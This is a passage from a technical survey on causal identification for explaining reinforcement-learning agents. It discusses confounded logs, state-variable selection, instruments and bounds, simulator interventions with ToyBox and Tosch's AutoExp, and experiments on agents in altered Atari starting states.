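Schulte and Poupart consider an objection based on Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk they are. If the gambler does not notice the effect of the drink, even their own experience is confounded. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs and hence the causes of its outputs. This is a good answer for the program, but not for a researcher who reads its logs. The researcher's probabilities are causal only if the logs contain all those inputs, including whatever the agent remembers.

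Some requests for an explanation fall outside the argument because they use knowledge of what happened later. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes, the team scores a moment later, and someone asks whether a shot would have scored. Given the later goal, the goalkeeper must have been injured, so a shot would certainly have scored. Without that knowledge, the probability of a shot scoring would have been ½. Schulte and Poupart call this a hindsight query and show that conditional probabilities cannot answer it in general, even for an agent that learns online. Answering it requires a structural causal model.

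### Which variables the recordings must include

Recording every cause of the agent's actions removes confounding, but a hidden state can still prevent identification. In a standard POMDP, the agent acts only on its current observation, so a log of observations and actions contains everything that systematically influences its choices. Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, conclude that POMDPs are still not identified in general. Because the hidden state carries over from one step to the next, an earlier observation can help predict future rewards even when we know the current one. A formula that treats the current observation as the full state therefore gives wrong answers.

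In Breakout, two consecutive frames are enough to work out the ball's velocity, but in the general case only the entire history is enough. Andersen and Zhao's negative conclusion applies to any shorter summary. However, long histories hardly ever repeat, so using the entire history makes positivity very difficult to satisfy.

Andersen and Zhao give three conditions under which a set of recorded variables can serve as the state for predicting the results of a new policy. First, once the researcher drops a variable from the state, it may not return at a later step. Second, given the current state, earlier states and actions must provide no further information about what comes next. Third, the state at the time of each action must block every path in the causal diagram that leads into that action and connects it to later outcomes, such as a path through a common cause. They also assume positivity,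 meaning that every action has a non-zero probability in every state.

Their running example is a shipping company that sets a price for containers every week and then receives bookings. If the staff rely on rumours about competitors' prices, which also affect bookings, no choice of recorded variables satisfies the conditions. If customers remember last week's price, the state has to include it. In a more elaborate simulation of this kind, a learning algorithm that ignored the previous price update produced a policy that earned 9–15% less than the staff's. With that variable added, the learned policy earned 10–62% more than the staff's, depending on how strongly customers reacted to price cuts.

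Adjusting for an additional recorded variable can also introduce bias. In another version of the example, port congestion reduces the ships' capacity and raises prices, while the state of the market affects both capacity and bookings. The company records capacity but neither of its two causes. Among weeks with the same capacity, a high price suggests congestion. Congestion should have reduced capacity, so the market was probably strong, and bookings will be high too. Adjusting for capacity therefore creates a correlation between price and bookings that has nothing to do with how customers respond to prices. Last week's price is a sufficient state without capacity. Logging capacity does no harm, but the researcher needs a causal diagram to decide whether to adjust for it.

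### When the analyst sees less or more than the agent

When the outcome is the agent's next action, hidden variables confound a concept's effect if they influence both the concept and the action. An agent's memory is an obvious candidate, because many agents carry information from one frame to the next and their earlier actions helped create their current situation.

Suppose an agent in a ball game stores a plan in memory, "left" or "right" with equal probability, and moves to the planned side wherever the ball is. Its earlier shots followed the same plan, so the ball is on the planned side in 80% of frames. An analyst who cannot see the plan finds that the agent moves right in 80% of the frames with the ball on the right and in 20% of those with the ball on the left. The apparent effect of the ball is 0.6, but moving the ball in a single frame would not change the agent's next action. A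 second agent, with no memory, that moves to the ball's side 80% of the time would produce the same percentages, and for that agent an effect of 0.6 is correct.

Each combination of ball position and action accounts for at least 10% of frames, so positivity is not the difficulty here. If the analyst logs the plan, comparing frames with the same plan shows that the ball's position makes no difference to the action. Because the agent is software, anyone who can run it can usually read its memory. But a real network's memory may consist of hundreds of numbers that never take exactly the same values twice. Adjusting for all of them again leaves too few comparable frames, and a shorter summary may omit the part that matters.

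The analyst may also observe variables that the agent does not. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of Pong in which a mask hides the opponent and the score. An analyst can still read the opponent's position from the game's internal variables. The opponent follows the ball, so its position will correlate with the moves of an agent that tracks the ball. But moving the hidden opponent cannot change the agent's next action, because the policy's inputs stay the same. It can change the outcome, since the opponent may now reach a shot that it would have missed. An analyst who looks only at the correlation could conclude that the agent uses the opponent's position, which it never receives. Adjusting for the agent's actual inputs avoids this error.

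A log may also contain consequences of the action. In driving data with coarse time steps, the car's own brake light appears in the same step as the decision to brake and predicts it almost perfectly. A program that imitates the probabilities in this log will brake only when its brake light is already on. Schulte and Poupart point out that switching the light on would not make the driver more likely to brake. They suggest that imitators instead match what the demonstrator would do if somebody put the demonstrator into a given state. An analyst explaining an agent wants to know the same thing, but Schulte and Poupart leave the method for future research.

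### Instruments and bounds

If nobody can record the confounder, a researcher may be able to use an instrument, a variable that influences the action and affects everything else only through it. Suppose a coach tosses a coin for each player close to the goal and shouts "shoot" or "hold". When told to shoot, 90% of healthy players and 50% of injured ones do so; when told to hold, 50% and 10% shoot anyway. As before, a healthy player's shot scores half the time and an injured player's never does.

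Overall, 35% of shots score, which overestimates the success rate if everyone shot. Every 100 players told to shoot take 70 shots and score 22.5 goals, while every 100 told to hold take 30 shots and score 12.5 goals. The 40 additional shots yield 10 additional goals, which gives the correct success rate of 25%. This works because the instruction to shoot raises the probability of shooting by 40 percentage points for healthy and injured players alike, so the additional shots come equally from both groups.

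Fu and colleagues extend this reasoning to MDPs with hidden confounders. The instrument must be independent of the confounder given the recorded state, change the action probabilities, and affect later states and rewards only through the action. The confounder must not alter how strongly the agent responds to the instrument. To work with recordings of limited length, they also assume that neither the instrument nor the confounder depends on the past once we know the current state. An injury that lasts for several decisions would normally violate this last assumption.

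Positivity is still required when using instruments. Fu and colleagues' formula divides by the probability of each value of the instrument and by the strength of the agent's response, so neither can be zero. An instrument also provides no information about a state that never occurs.

To identify a concept's effect on the agent's behaviour, we need an instrument that affects that concept. A random deflection of the ball might qualify if it were independent of the agent's memory and affected the next action only through the ball's current position. It would have to happen immediately before that action, because otherwise the agent's memory of it could also affect the action.

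Bounds require less. Li and colleagues derive a lower limit on the total reward that an agent can achieve after taking action x in state s, using data from a demonstrator that sees more than the learner. In simplified notation, with Q for the limit, it is

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) · [r + γV(next state)] + (1 − P(x | s)) · [a + γV(worst state)]

Here P(x | s) is how often the demonstrator took x in s, r is the average reward that followed, a is the lowest possible reward, and γ discounts later rewards. V is the value of Q for the best action in a state, and the first bracket averages it over the next states in the data. The formula uses the recorded outcomes for the cases in which the demonstrator chose x and the worst possible outcome for the rest. If only the immediate goal counts, it gives ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼ for a close player's shot. This equals the true value when health affects scoring and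 is below the true value of ½ when it does not.

The bound remains valid if the demonstrator never took x in s, but P(x | s) is then zero and the bound reduces to the worst case. Bounds of this kind therefore require positivity of actions to be informative, but not to be correct.

Li and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this formula and tested it on 12 Atari games in which a mask hid part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. After a million steps, its average score was 1.04 on a scale where random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 1. Two standard algorithms that learned from the same demonstrations reached 0.10 and 0.09. Confounding cannot fully explain this gap, because a standard algorithm that had unconfounded data from playing the masked games itself reached only 0.13. Li and colleagues report that this algorithm began to improve after about three million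 steps. The formula's derivation also assumes that the environment draws the hidden variable afresh at each step, whereas the hidden opponent in Pong moves gradually from one frame to the next. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of caution helps an agent learn from another player's games, but weaker evidence about how well it corrects for confounding.

A cautious estimate may be good enough to choose a good policy but too vague to explain one. For the agent with the hidden plan, the same worst-case reasoning puts the probability of moving right between 0.4 and 0.9 if someone sets the ball on the right, and between 0.1 and 0.6 if someone sets it on the left. The effect of the ball could therefore be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. That range covers the agent that ignores the ball, the one that usually follows it, and even one that tends to move away from it. With two ball positions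 and two actions, the range is always 1 wide, however many frames the analyst collects. To narrow it, the analyst has to add an assumption, record the plan, or move the ball.

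## What setting concepts in a simulator makes identifiable

A researcher who controls the simulator can pause the game, set the positions they want, such as the ball and the paddle on opposite sides of the screen, and let the agent continue from there. They don't have to wait for those positions to occur in play. Tosch built a program that runs such experiments automatically, and formally defined which states an experimenter may set.

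### Concept space and Assumption 1

An MDP describes a game by its transition probabilities. Tosch describes it instead as a deterministic machine M, because an experimenter has to run the game as well as reason about it. All randomness comes from a seed γ, a number that fixes everything the program's random number generator will produce. Once the seed is fixed, the machine turns a state and an action into exactly one next state, and the policy turns a state into exactly one action:

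M_γ(s, a) = s′

π_γ(s) = a

The agent and the game may have different seeds. The set of on-policy states, O(π, M), lies inside concept space, C_M.

Assumption 1 is that both functions are total on C_M. For every seed and every state in C_M, the policy returns an action, and the machine returns a next state for each possible action. Tosch justifies this on the grounds that anyone can run the two programs on a state and see whether they crash. Tosch also infers that a game which starts in C_M stays there. A test for crashes does not establish this, since a game could move from a sensible position to a senseless one without crashing, so it is safer to treat it as a second assumption.

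The definition of concept space comes from *Proposed Formalism for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an unpublished laboratory memorandum that Clary wrote in June 2019. According to a footnote by Tosch, concept space includes states that are neither on-policy nor off-policy, as long as they are "meaningful". The footnote's example comes from Amidar, a maze game in which the player fills in line segments while avoiding enemies. Witty and colleagues started an agent on boards where segments were already filled in. No agent could have met these patterns in training, but a reasonable observer would still expect a good player to cope with them.

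"Meaningful" has no formal test here, and Clary's later published work does not provide one. In *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, Clary (2023) asks when someone can answer causal questions about an altered environment from observations of the original one. Clary names positivity and exchangeability (roughly, that the compared groups would respond alike to the same treatment) as conditions that make such effects identifiable. The paper contains only proof sketches and does not use the term "concept space".

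Tosch conjectures that researchers can identify some causal effects only by intervening in concept space, and suggests how one might prove it. Unreachable states never appear in recordings, so positivity fails for them by definition, and nobody can observe what the agent does there. Researchers also cannot use observational data to distinguish between causal diagrams that imply the same independencies among the variables.

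One example is enough to prove the conjecture, taken literally, and the simplified Pong of the earlier sections provides one. In that game the opponent's paddle always matches the ball's height, whoever is playing, so even recordings of every possible policy are consistent with any effect of the opponent's height between 0 and 1. An experimenter can identify the effect by setting the ball high and the opponent low, then the reverse, and measuring the two missing probabilities. The word "only" in the conjecture has to be understood relative to what else the researcher knows, because someone who could read the agent's rule would not need the experiment. The example also does not show whether an agent could learn to handle such states, which Tosch wanted a full proof to address.

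### How setting a state supplies the missing combinations

In the reduced Breakout of the earlier sections, the effect of the ball's side on the agent's next move was ½(1 + q − r). Here q is the probability that the agent moves right when the ball is on the right and the paddle is on the left, and r is the probability that it moves right when the ball is on the left and the paddle is on the right. Recordings of a good player did not determine q or r.

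To find q, the experimenter copies a recorded state in which both objects are on the left and moves the ball to the right. The game draws the new frame, the agent receives it, and the experimenter records the action. If the agent chooses at random, the experimenter repeats this with new seeds or reads the probabilities from the network's output. The same procedure with the sides exchanged gives r. The experimenter now decides how often each combination occurs, so positivity no longer depends on how well the agent plays.

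The procedure also removes confounding. In the previous section's example, if the experimenter places the ball without regard to the agent's hidden plan, the plan and the ball's side are no longer correlated, and the spurious effect of 0.6 disappears.

Setting concepts in a simulator still requires a form of the stability assumption that Dawid and Didelez required for medical data. The agent must respond to a state in the same way whether the state arose in play or the experimenter set it. For a fixed program without memory, this is true by construction. However, many Atari agents receive the last four frames together so that they can detect movement. If the experimenter moves the ball from left to right in only the newest frame, the ball appears to jump. Rewriting all four frames is a different intervention and may produce a different action. Similarly, if an agent carries memory from step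 to step, a complete specification of the state must include the contents of that memory.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, include the agent's memory in the state for this reason. Their simulator can rewind a run, change something and start a new branch, even one that the system would never enter by itself, such as one where a lava tile appears next to the agent. Earlier runs contain no information about what follows such a change, so the experimenter has to estimate the probabilities of later events from new runs that start at the altered state.

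One of their experiments has the same structure as the ball and the paddle. An agent walks through a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor is grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type indicated the pill's location. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill location. In mazes of the kind A had trained on, both agents went left in 99.6% of cases when the pill was on the left. Interventions distinguished the agents more clearly than anything in their ordinary behaviour. When Déletang and colleagues set the pill to the left independently of the floor, B still went left in 99.6% of cases, but A did so in only 53.6%. When they set the floor instead, A went about 99% of the time to the side that floor type had indicated in training, and B did so about half the time.

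### Seeds and single cases

The effects discussed so far are probabilities over many runs. People also ask about one particular run, such as whether an agent that just missed the ball would have hit it with a wider paddle. Knowing the transition probabilities exactly is generally not enough to answer such a question.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with a single step that can lead to four next states. Action a leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Action a′ leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent takes a and arrives in state 2, and the question is which state it would have reached if it had taken a′ instead.

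Suppose a program draws a number U between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Since a led to state 2, U must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a′, state 2 occupies the range from 0 to 0.25 and state 3 the range from 0.25 to 0.5, so a′ would have led to state 3. A second program uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3. U must again have been between 0.25 and 0.5, but under a′ that range now belongs to state 4. Both programs match every transition probability, so no amount of data from either action can show which answer is right.

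In medicine, nobody can inspect the program, so a researcher has to choose an assumption. Oberst and Sontag propose one that rules out the first answer, because switching to a′ made state 3 less likely and left the probability of state 2 unchanged. The assumption is sensible, but the data cannot test it. Their conference slides illustrate why the actual outcome matters with a patient who receives antibiotics for an infection and has a drug reaction. A new policy would have begun with the same antibiotics, but a fresh simulation might show the infection clearing. Oberst and Sontag call that comparison unfair, because this patient is known to react to the drug.

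A simulator's program is available, so the experimenter can restore the saved state and the state of the random number generator, change one thing and run the game again. With the seed fixed, M_γ produces one definite result, which setting states alone does not ensure.

That answer depends partly on how the game is coded. In the four-state example, a programmer could reorder the states without any change a player would notice, and the answer would change from state 3 to state 4. In long runs, if the altered game draws one more random number than the original, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the concept. A single-case answer is therefore more convincing if it holds when the seed is changed.

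### Editing pixels and editing the game

Everything above presumes that the experimenter changes the thing they mean to change. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) draw a causal graph of an agent that plays from images:

game state → pixels → network → action

The game state holds the positions of the objects, and a fixed function turns that state into an image. The network uses the image to compute a score for each action, and the scores determine the action. An experimenter can intervene on the pixels, for example by blurring a region or painting over an object, or on the game state. Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they alter.

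| Class of intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | unchanged | unchanged | adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | unchanged | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | teleporting the agent to a new position |

Distortions can produce images that the game would never draw from any state. The network returns an output for any grid of numbers of the right size, but training never constrained its output for these images. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's function "may not be well-defined" for them, which is too strong as a mathematical claim. Delfosse and colleagues created such images when they made the opponent in Pong invisible while it went on playing, so the fall in the agents' scores was ambiguous by itself.

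The same point shows that Assumption 1 requires little of a neural network. The part about the policy holds even for random noise. The part about the machine excludes noise but may still allow a state with a ball inside a brick, so the word "meaningful" has to rule out such states. Identification is unaffected, because the effect in an altered state is defined as whatever the network does in that state. But an experiment in one strange state doesn't show whether the result helps to explain the agent's ordinary play.

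The fat-hand class takes its name from the causal modelling literature, where the term means an intervention that aims at one variable and unintentionally alters others. The pattern in the table is broader than this definition. Moving the ball to learn the effect of its position fits the pattern, because it changes the pixels, the game state and the concept of interest, but it is a fat-hand intervention only if it also changes something else that matters to the question. For some concepts this is unavoidable. For example, no edit can change just one of the ball's position, the paddle's position and the distance between them. Déletang and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants to make arbitrary interventions to choose logically independent variables.

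Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox to edit the game state when they tested claims about what agents attend to. ToyBox is a set of three reimplemented Atari games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, *TOYBOX*, 2019). A researcher can pause a game at any frame, export its state as readable text, edit the text and resume. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard platform for Atari research, does not allow this. ToyBox is also faster, producing about 230,000 frames of Breakout per second on a laptop, compared with 52,000 for the Arcade Learning Environment.

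ToyBox only approximates the Atari games because their source code was not available. Agents reached similar scores whether they trained and played in ToyBox or in the original games, but Tosch reports that Breakout agents trained in one version could not score in the other. An experiment in ToyBox therefore identifies effects on agents trained in ToyBox, and these effects may not carry over to agents trained in the original game, even though the two versions look almost the same to a person.

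### Concepts that leave the state open

"Move the ball to the right-hand side" is nearly a complete instruction, but setting other concepts can be done in many ways. Amidar has five enemies, so an experimenter can keep any of ten pairs when setting the number of enemies to two. If the agent flees from the nearest enemy, its next move may depend on which pair remains. Tosch hopes that in such cases all the ways of setting a concept have the same effect, and regards the concept as a bad choice for a causal model if they do not. If the effects differ, do(number of enemies = 2) has no single effect until the experimenter adds a rule for removing enemies, and the result then depends on that rule as well as the number.

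Tosch calls the individual entries in the game's state atomic attributes, and variables built from several of them composite variables. In the simpler type of composite variable, the experimenter can set the parts in any order. One example is the colour of the top row of bricks, which consists of separate red, green and blue values for each brick. In the other type, the order matters because some values depend on others. For example, to set the horizontal distance between the ball and the paddle, Tosch's code picks one of the two objects at random and draws a position for it. It then places the other object at the required distance, on a randomly chosen side.

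StayAlive is a scripted player that moves left when the ball is to its left and right when the ball is to its right. If this way of setting distance is used to set it to 40 pixels, the ball will be on the left in about half of the runs and on the right in the other half, so StayAlive moves left about half the time. The result is the same at 10 pixels. Distance therefore appears to have no effect on which way StayAlive moves, even though the signed difference between the two positions fully determines the move. If the code instead kept the paddle fixed and moved the ball further out on the side where it already was, it would also set the distance to 40, but it would measure a different effect, because each run would keep its original direction.

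Even a complete description of the state can be a poor variable to experiment with. A single 108-digit binary number can encode which of Breakout's 108 bricks are present, but Tosch warns that nearby numbers need not describe similar boards. In the extreme case, adding 1 to the number for a board missing one brick restores that brick and removes all the others. An experimenter who samples small changes to the number can therefore make large changes to the board.

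The rules of the game can also undo a setting. Tosch and colleagues found that the enemies in Amidar follow fixed loops, and they reproduced this with a table that lists where each enemy should be at each moment. If an experimenter moves an enemy, it "teleports" to its next scheduled place one step later. The agent may still react to the one frame in which the enemy is out of place, so the setting can have a real effect on the agent's next action. But to study how the agent handles a pursuit, the experimenter has to replace the table with a rule that makes each enemy's movement depend on its current position.

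Tosch proposes an automatic check for this. It runs the original and altered states forward one step with the same action, and counts how many attributes differ between them before and after the step. If fewer differ afterwards, the game has undone part of the change, and the system should report an error. If more differ, the change has spread to other variables, and the system should give a warning. The count is crude, since one attribute may return to its old value while another changes, but it would catch an enemy that jumps back into place.

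### How AutoExp searches for explanations

AutoExp is Tosch's program for finding which changes to a game would have altered what an agent did. The user supplies an outcome, such as "the agent aimed right", and an alternative, such as "the agent aimed left". The two must be mutually exclusive, and the agent must do each at some point in normal play. The agent StayAlive never misses the ball, so users may not ask AutoExp why it hit the ball rather than missed it. Tosch thus restricts the behaviour to what the agent does in normal play, but allows interventions anywhere in concept space.

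The program must then choose when to intervene. One frame before the ball lands on a well-placed paddle, no action can make the agent miss, and if another change does produce a miss, we learn more about the game than about the agent. AutoExp starts from the latest moment that leaves enough frames to detect the alternative. If no change there produces it, the program doubles the distance back in time and tries again, until it reaches the start of the recorded window. Doubling is fast, but Tosch acknowledges that it can skip the critical moment.

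Next, AutoExp picks a variable, by default uniformly at random from all the atomic attributes. Breakout has over 1,500 of these, and most describe bricks, so most of the search is over brick attributes. The user can exclude attributes or add composite variables. Before moving on to a new attribute, AutoExp tries more values of the ones it has already selected, which can take a long time for continuous attributes.

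To choose a value, the program fits a smooth curve to the values that the attribute took in recorded play and draws from that curve, ignoring the rest of the state. Tosch treats this as an approximation and would prefer to draw values that are likely given everything else on the screen. For the ball and the paddle, however, that would almost never produce the missing combination, because when a good player's paddle is on the left, the ball is almost always on the left too. The program's cruder method does produce it, because it can combine values that each appear in the recordings but rarely appear together.

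Finally, AutoExp runs the game forward from the altered state and checks whether the alternative occurs. This partly answers Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), who argue that existing methods for explaining agents ignore chance and the order of events, and so can suggest changes that are hard to bring about or do not produce the desired outcome. AutoExp checks whether a change produces the outcome, but not whether any player could bring the change about.

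The program changes one factor at a time, where a factor is an atomic attribute or a composite variable. Statisticians usually prefer to vary several factors together, because this is more efficient and reveals interactions, but Tosch gives several reasons for not doing so here. An atomic attribute and a composite variable that contains it would overwrite each other. The game may link attributes that look separate, as when it computes the ball's direction from its velocity. And with over 1,500 attributes, even a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations would be too many to run. As a result, AutoExp does not detect anything that requires two separate changes, such as making StayAlive miss the ball.

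Tosch defines strong and weak counterfactual explanations. A strong explanation requires that, with the seed fixed, the original run produces the outcome and the same run with the changed variables produces the alternative. A weak explanation is statistical, for cases in which the experimenter cannot control the agent's randomness. It requires the alternative to be more probable after the change than the original outcome was without it.

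The weak definition can count a concept as an explanation even when it has no effect. Suppose an agent aims left in 40% of replays and right in 30%, whatever the colour of the bricks. If we observe it aiming right and then recolour a brick, the probability of aiming left after the change (40%) exceeds the probability of aiming right without it (30%), so the colour counts as an explanation. The definition should instead compare the probability of the same outcome with and without the change. Tosch describes using an odds ratio to judge whether an intervention has a general effect, which fixes the problem in practice but not in the definition.

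Tosch also ranks explanations on four levels, according to what they are about. The least useful explanation is that the agent acted at random. An explanation about the game is slightly better, such as that the ball was placed directly above the paddle, so the agent could hardly miss. Explanations that restate how the researcher measured the outcome rank above that. The best explanations name a variable that the agent's policy uses but the measurement does not.

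### Results on agents with known rules

Tosch tested AutoExp on four scripted Breakout players, whose rules show what a correct explanation would be. For each player and each of eight outcomes, AutoExp ran 30 times over the atomic attributes, with a limit of 12 hours per run. StayAlive and a variant called SmarterStayAlive yielded no explanations, mostly because they never showed the outcome in question or never showed its alternative.

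The other two players are more informative. StayAliveJitter follows the ball's horizontal position but sometimes moves at random. Target does much the same until it has scored. After that, Target looks for the column with the fewest remaining bricks whenever the ball comes close, and tries to aim there. Its rule uses the ball's height and the bricks, which StayAliveJitter's rule does not use. The table combines the strong explanations for aiming left and aiming right, with 60 runs for each player.

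| Attribute that changed the direction of aim | StayAliveJitter | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's height | 27 | 18 |
| Paddle's horizontal position | 7 | 4 |
| Ball's horizontal position | 2 | 7 |
| An attribute of one brick | 3 | 1 |
| None found within 12 hours | 21 | 30 |

The ball's height was the most common explanation for both players, although only Target uses it. Aim is measured by which third of the paddle the ball is above, so the measurement does not depend on height. For StayAliveJitter, the height must therefore have affected aim through the game itself, for instance by changing when the ball next bounced. A researcher with only these results could not tell which player uses the ball's height.

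This failure comes from the choice of outcome. Aim happens over several frames, so both the policy and the game contribute to it. If the experimenter had changed the ball's height and looked only at the next action, with the agent's random draws held fixed, StayAliveJitter would have shown no effect in any state. Target would have shown one in some states where the ball was near the paddle. The simulator makes the effects on aim and on the next action identifiable, but only the effect on the next action isolates the policy.

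Fixing the seed did not remove every chance result either. When Tosch asked why StayAliveJitter had missed the ball, 12 of the 30 runs timed out, two returned the ball's horizontal velocity, and 16 each returned a different brick attribute. Four of those attributes were colours. StayAliveJitter's rule does not use colour, and colour should not affect the ball's path, so some randomness was probably still uncontrolled. When the agent's randomness was not controlled, 16 of the 30 runs for another outcome, moving in the opposite direction to the ball, also returned brick attributes that the rule does not use. Tosch attributes these explanations to chance.

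Replication is the natural remedy, and Tosch used it to test one promising explanation, that StayAliveJitter aimed right because of the paddle's horizontal position. Tosch took four runs in which AutoExp had found this explanation and replayed the original and altered states with 100 new seeds each.

| Paddle's position, original → altered | Aimed right, original | Aimed left, original | Aimed right, altered | Aimed left, altered |
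|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 → 139.8 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 8 → 23.8 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 224 → 240.3 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 100 → 136 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The effect is large in three of the four cases and small in the first. But aiming right was uncommon in the original states, so the searches were for explanations of something that usually would not have happened. The result also reveals little about the policy. Moving the paddle to the right puts the ball above a part of the paddle further to the left. The program classifies this as aiming left, and did so within three steps of the change. On Tosch's scale, this is at least partly an explanation of how the researcher measured the outcome.

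Prior knowledge made the search much quicker. Tosch first added a composite variable for the straight-line distance between the ball and the paddle, and removed enough brick attributes to bring the total below 1,000. Only two of 30 runs finished within six hours. One returned the paddle's position and the other the distance. Tosch then cut the list to 11 atomic attributes and three composite variables, and swapped the outcome with its alternative so that the behaviour to explain came later in the game. At the first time point, 72 interventions failed. The program then moved further back, where the first intervention it tried, changing the distance, succeeded. The whole search took about five minutes. This shows that the look-back mechanism works, but Tosch could shorten the list so drastically because they already knew the agent's rule.

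Target remained difficult to explain. Among its strong explanations, no brick attribute came up more than once for any outcome, although the bricks determine where Target aims. Tosch suggests that Target bases its decisions on quantities it computes from many atomic attributes, and uses these quantities only in particular, possibly rare situations. A uniform search that changes one attribute at a time is unlikely to change the right brick at the right moment.

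### Results on trained networks

The deep agents were ten networks that Tosch had trained on Breakout with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm. AutoExp made 30 runs for each, again over all the atomic attributes.

| Result | Runs out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Timed out after 12 hours | 195 |
| Paddle's horizontal position | 15 |
| Ball's horizontal position | 3 |
| Ball's horizontal velocity | 3 |
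| An attribute that came up only once | 43 |
| Not reported | 41 |

Of the 43 attributes that came up only once, 42 belonged to bricks and the other was the paddle's speed. If the 64 explanations had fallen at random on over 1,500 attributes, each attribute would have come up about 0.04 times on average. The paddle's position came up 15 times, which is far too often for chance, so it must make a difference to the outcome. The attributes that came up once look much more like accidents.

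We cannot tell from these numbers whether the networks' policies use the paddle's position. Changing that position could change StayAliveJitter's measured aim almost immediately, and the same geometry applies to a network's paddle. The 195 runs that timed out are not evidence that no single change would have worked, because most may never have changed the relevant attribute at the relevant time. Tosch presents AutoExp as a tool for exploration and concludes that its successful explanations for the scripted players were about the game or how the outcome was measured. None of those players was suited to testing whether AutoExp can find the most useful kind of explanation, a variable that only the policy uses.

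## How trained agents respond to states they did not meet in training

AutoExp searched for interventions automatically. Other researchers started from a specific question about a trained agent and chose the interventions by hand. Their experiments from 2018 to 2022 found large effects, often in single agents. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeated the tests on a larger number of newer agents.

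### Amidar from altered starting positions

In 2018, Witty and colleagues tested deep Q-networks on the maze game Amidar. A deep Q-network estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Every training game began from the same position, and training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

The researchers produced off-policy states in three ways. The agent took over from a position in a human player's game, took over from another trained network, or played by itself and then made 10 or 20 random moves. The change came after 100, 200 or up to 900 steps. These methods don't require access to the game's internal state, but they change many things at once. A position from a human game differs from the agent's own in where the player stands, which segments are full and where the enemies are, so if the agent earns less reward,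 we can't tell which difference caused the loss.

To create unreachable states, the researchers used an editable copy of Amidar and changed one feature of the board before play began. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of altered board to see how much reward an agent could learn to earn there.

| Change to the starting board | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the baseline agent's |
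|---|---|
| One vertical line segment added | 94% |
| One enemy shifted 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four line segments already filled in | 77% |
| Player moved to a random free position | 90% |

The baseline agent, which trained only on the normal board, did worst when segments were already full or the player started elsewhere. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it completed a segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

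The network also overestimated its future reward in the off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in normal games its errors were small and about equally often positive and negative. Witty and colleagues found that overestimation was greatest where reward was lowest. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because they subtracted the reward from the estimate and divided the result by the reward, so the same estimate gives a larger error when the reward is lower. The overestimation is still informative, since the network could in principle have given low, accurate estimates when reward was low.

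Because each unreachable state differs from the normal start in one chosen feature, the experiment identifies that feature's effect on this agent's total reward. Total reward depends on both the policy and the game, so the benchmark agents are needed to rule out that the altered game is simply harder. The 77% and 90% figures rule this out for the two worst cases by showing that an agent can learn to play well from those starts. The baseline agent's collapse therefore came from what it had learned.

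Witty and colleagues do not explain the 14% for boards with enemies removed, but it cannot mean that these boards offer less reward. In their description of the game, reward comes from completing segments, touching an enemy ends the game, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable whatever the player does. Any sequence of moves that survives all five enemies would therefore also survive with some of them gone and complete the same segments. A policy that earns at least the baseline reward must exist, and the benchmark agent did not find it. Perhaps the changing number of enemies made learning harder, the training run failed, or the figure is a misprint. Whatever the cause, the 14% is not an upper limit for judging the baseline agent, and it does not show that removing enemies is an unreasonable intervention.

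### Why random starting moves helped

Witty and colleagues tried several ways to make the agent less brittle. Stopping training early and shrinking the network helped a little. Starting every training game with 50 random moves helped most. It almost doubled the reward from human positions and from all five kinds of unreachable state, and the resulting agent beat the baseline agent in every condition.

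It is not obvious why this should work for unreachable states, since random moves lead only to reachable ones. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a small example. An agent has to walk to the centre of a cross-shaped board. Each of the four training versions has a different starting arm and background colour. Along the best route in each version, the colour perfectly predicts the correct move, so the agent can learn to respond to the colour and ignore its own position.

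The agent has the same problem as a researcher with recordings of a good player, because both lack the combinations that would distinguish two explanations. If the agent explores first, it sees each colour in every part of the board, and colour stops predicting the correct move. In 100 training runs, agents that explored first handled background colours they had never seen, while agents trained in the standard way did not.

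Something similar may have happened in Amidar. When every game starts identically, the player's position, the full segments and the enemies' positions all change together, and random opening moves weaken these correlations. Even with exploration, Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge, a network can respond correctly to every reachable state and still respond wrongly to an unreachable one.

### Testing explanations drawn from saliency maps

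A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. To make one, a researcher might blur a small region, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the image. In 2019, Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers to see how researchers were using these maps to explain agents, and found 46 relevant claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers treated a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims. For one of those, the evidence was more saliency maps from additional games, so only two of the 46 had been tested by changing what was on the screen.

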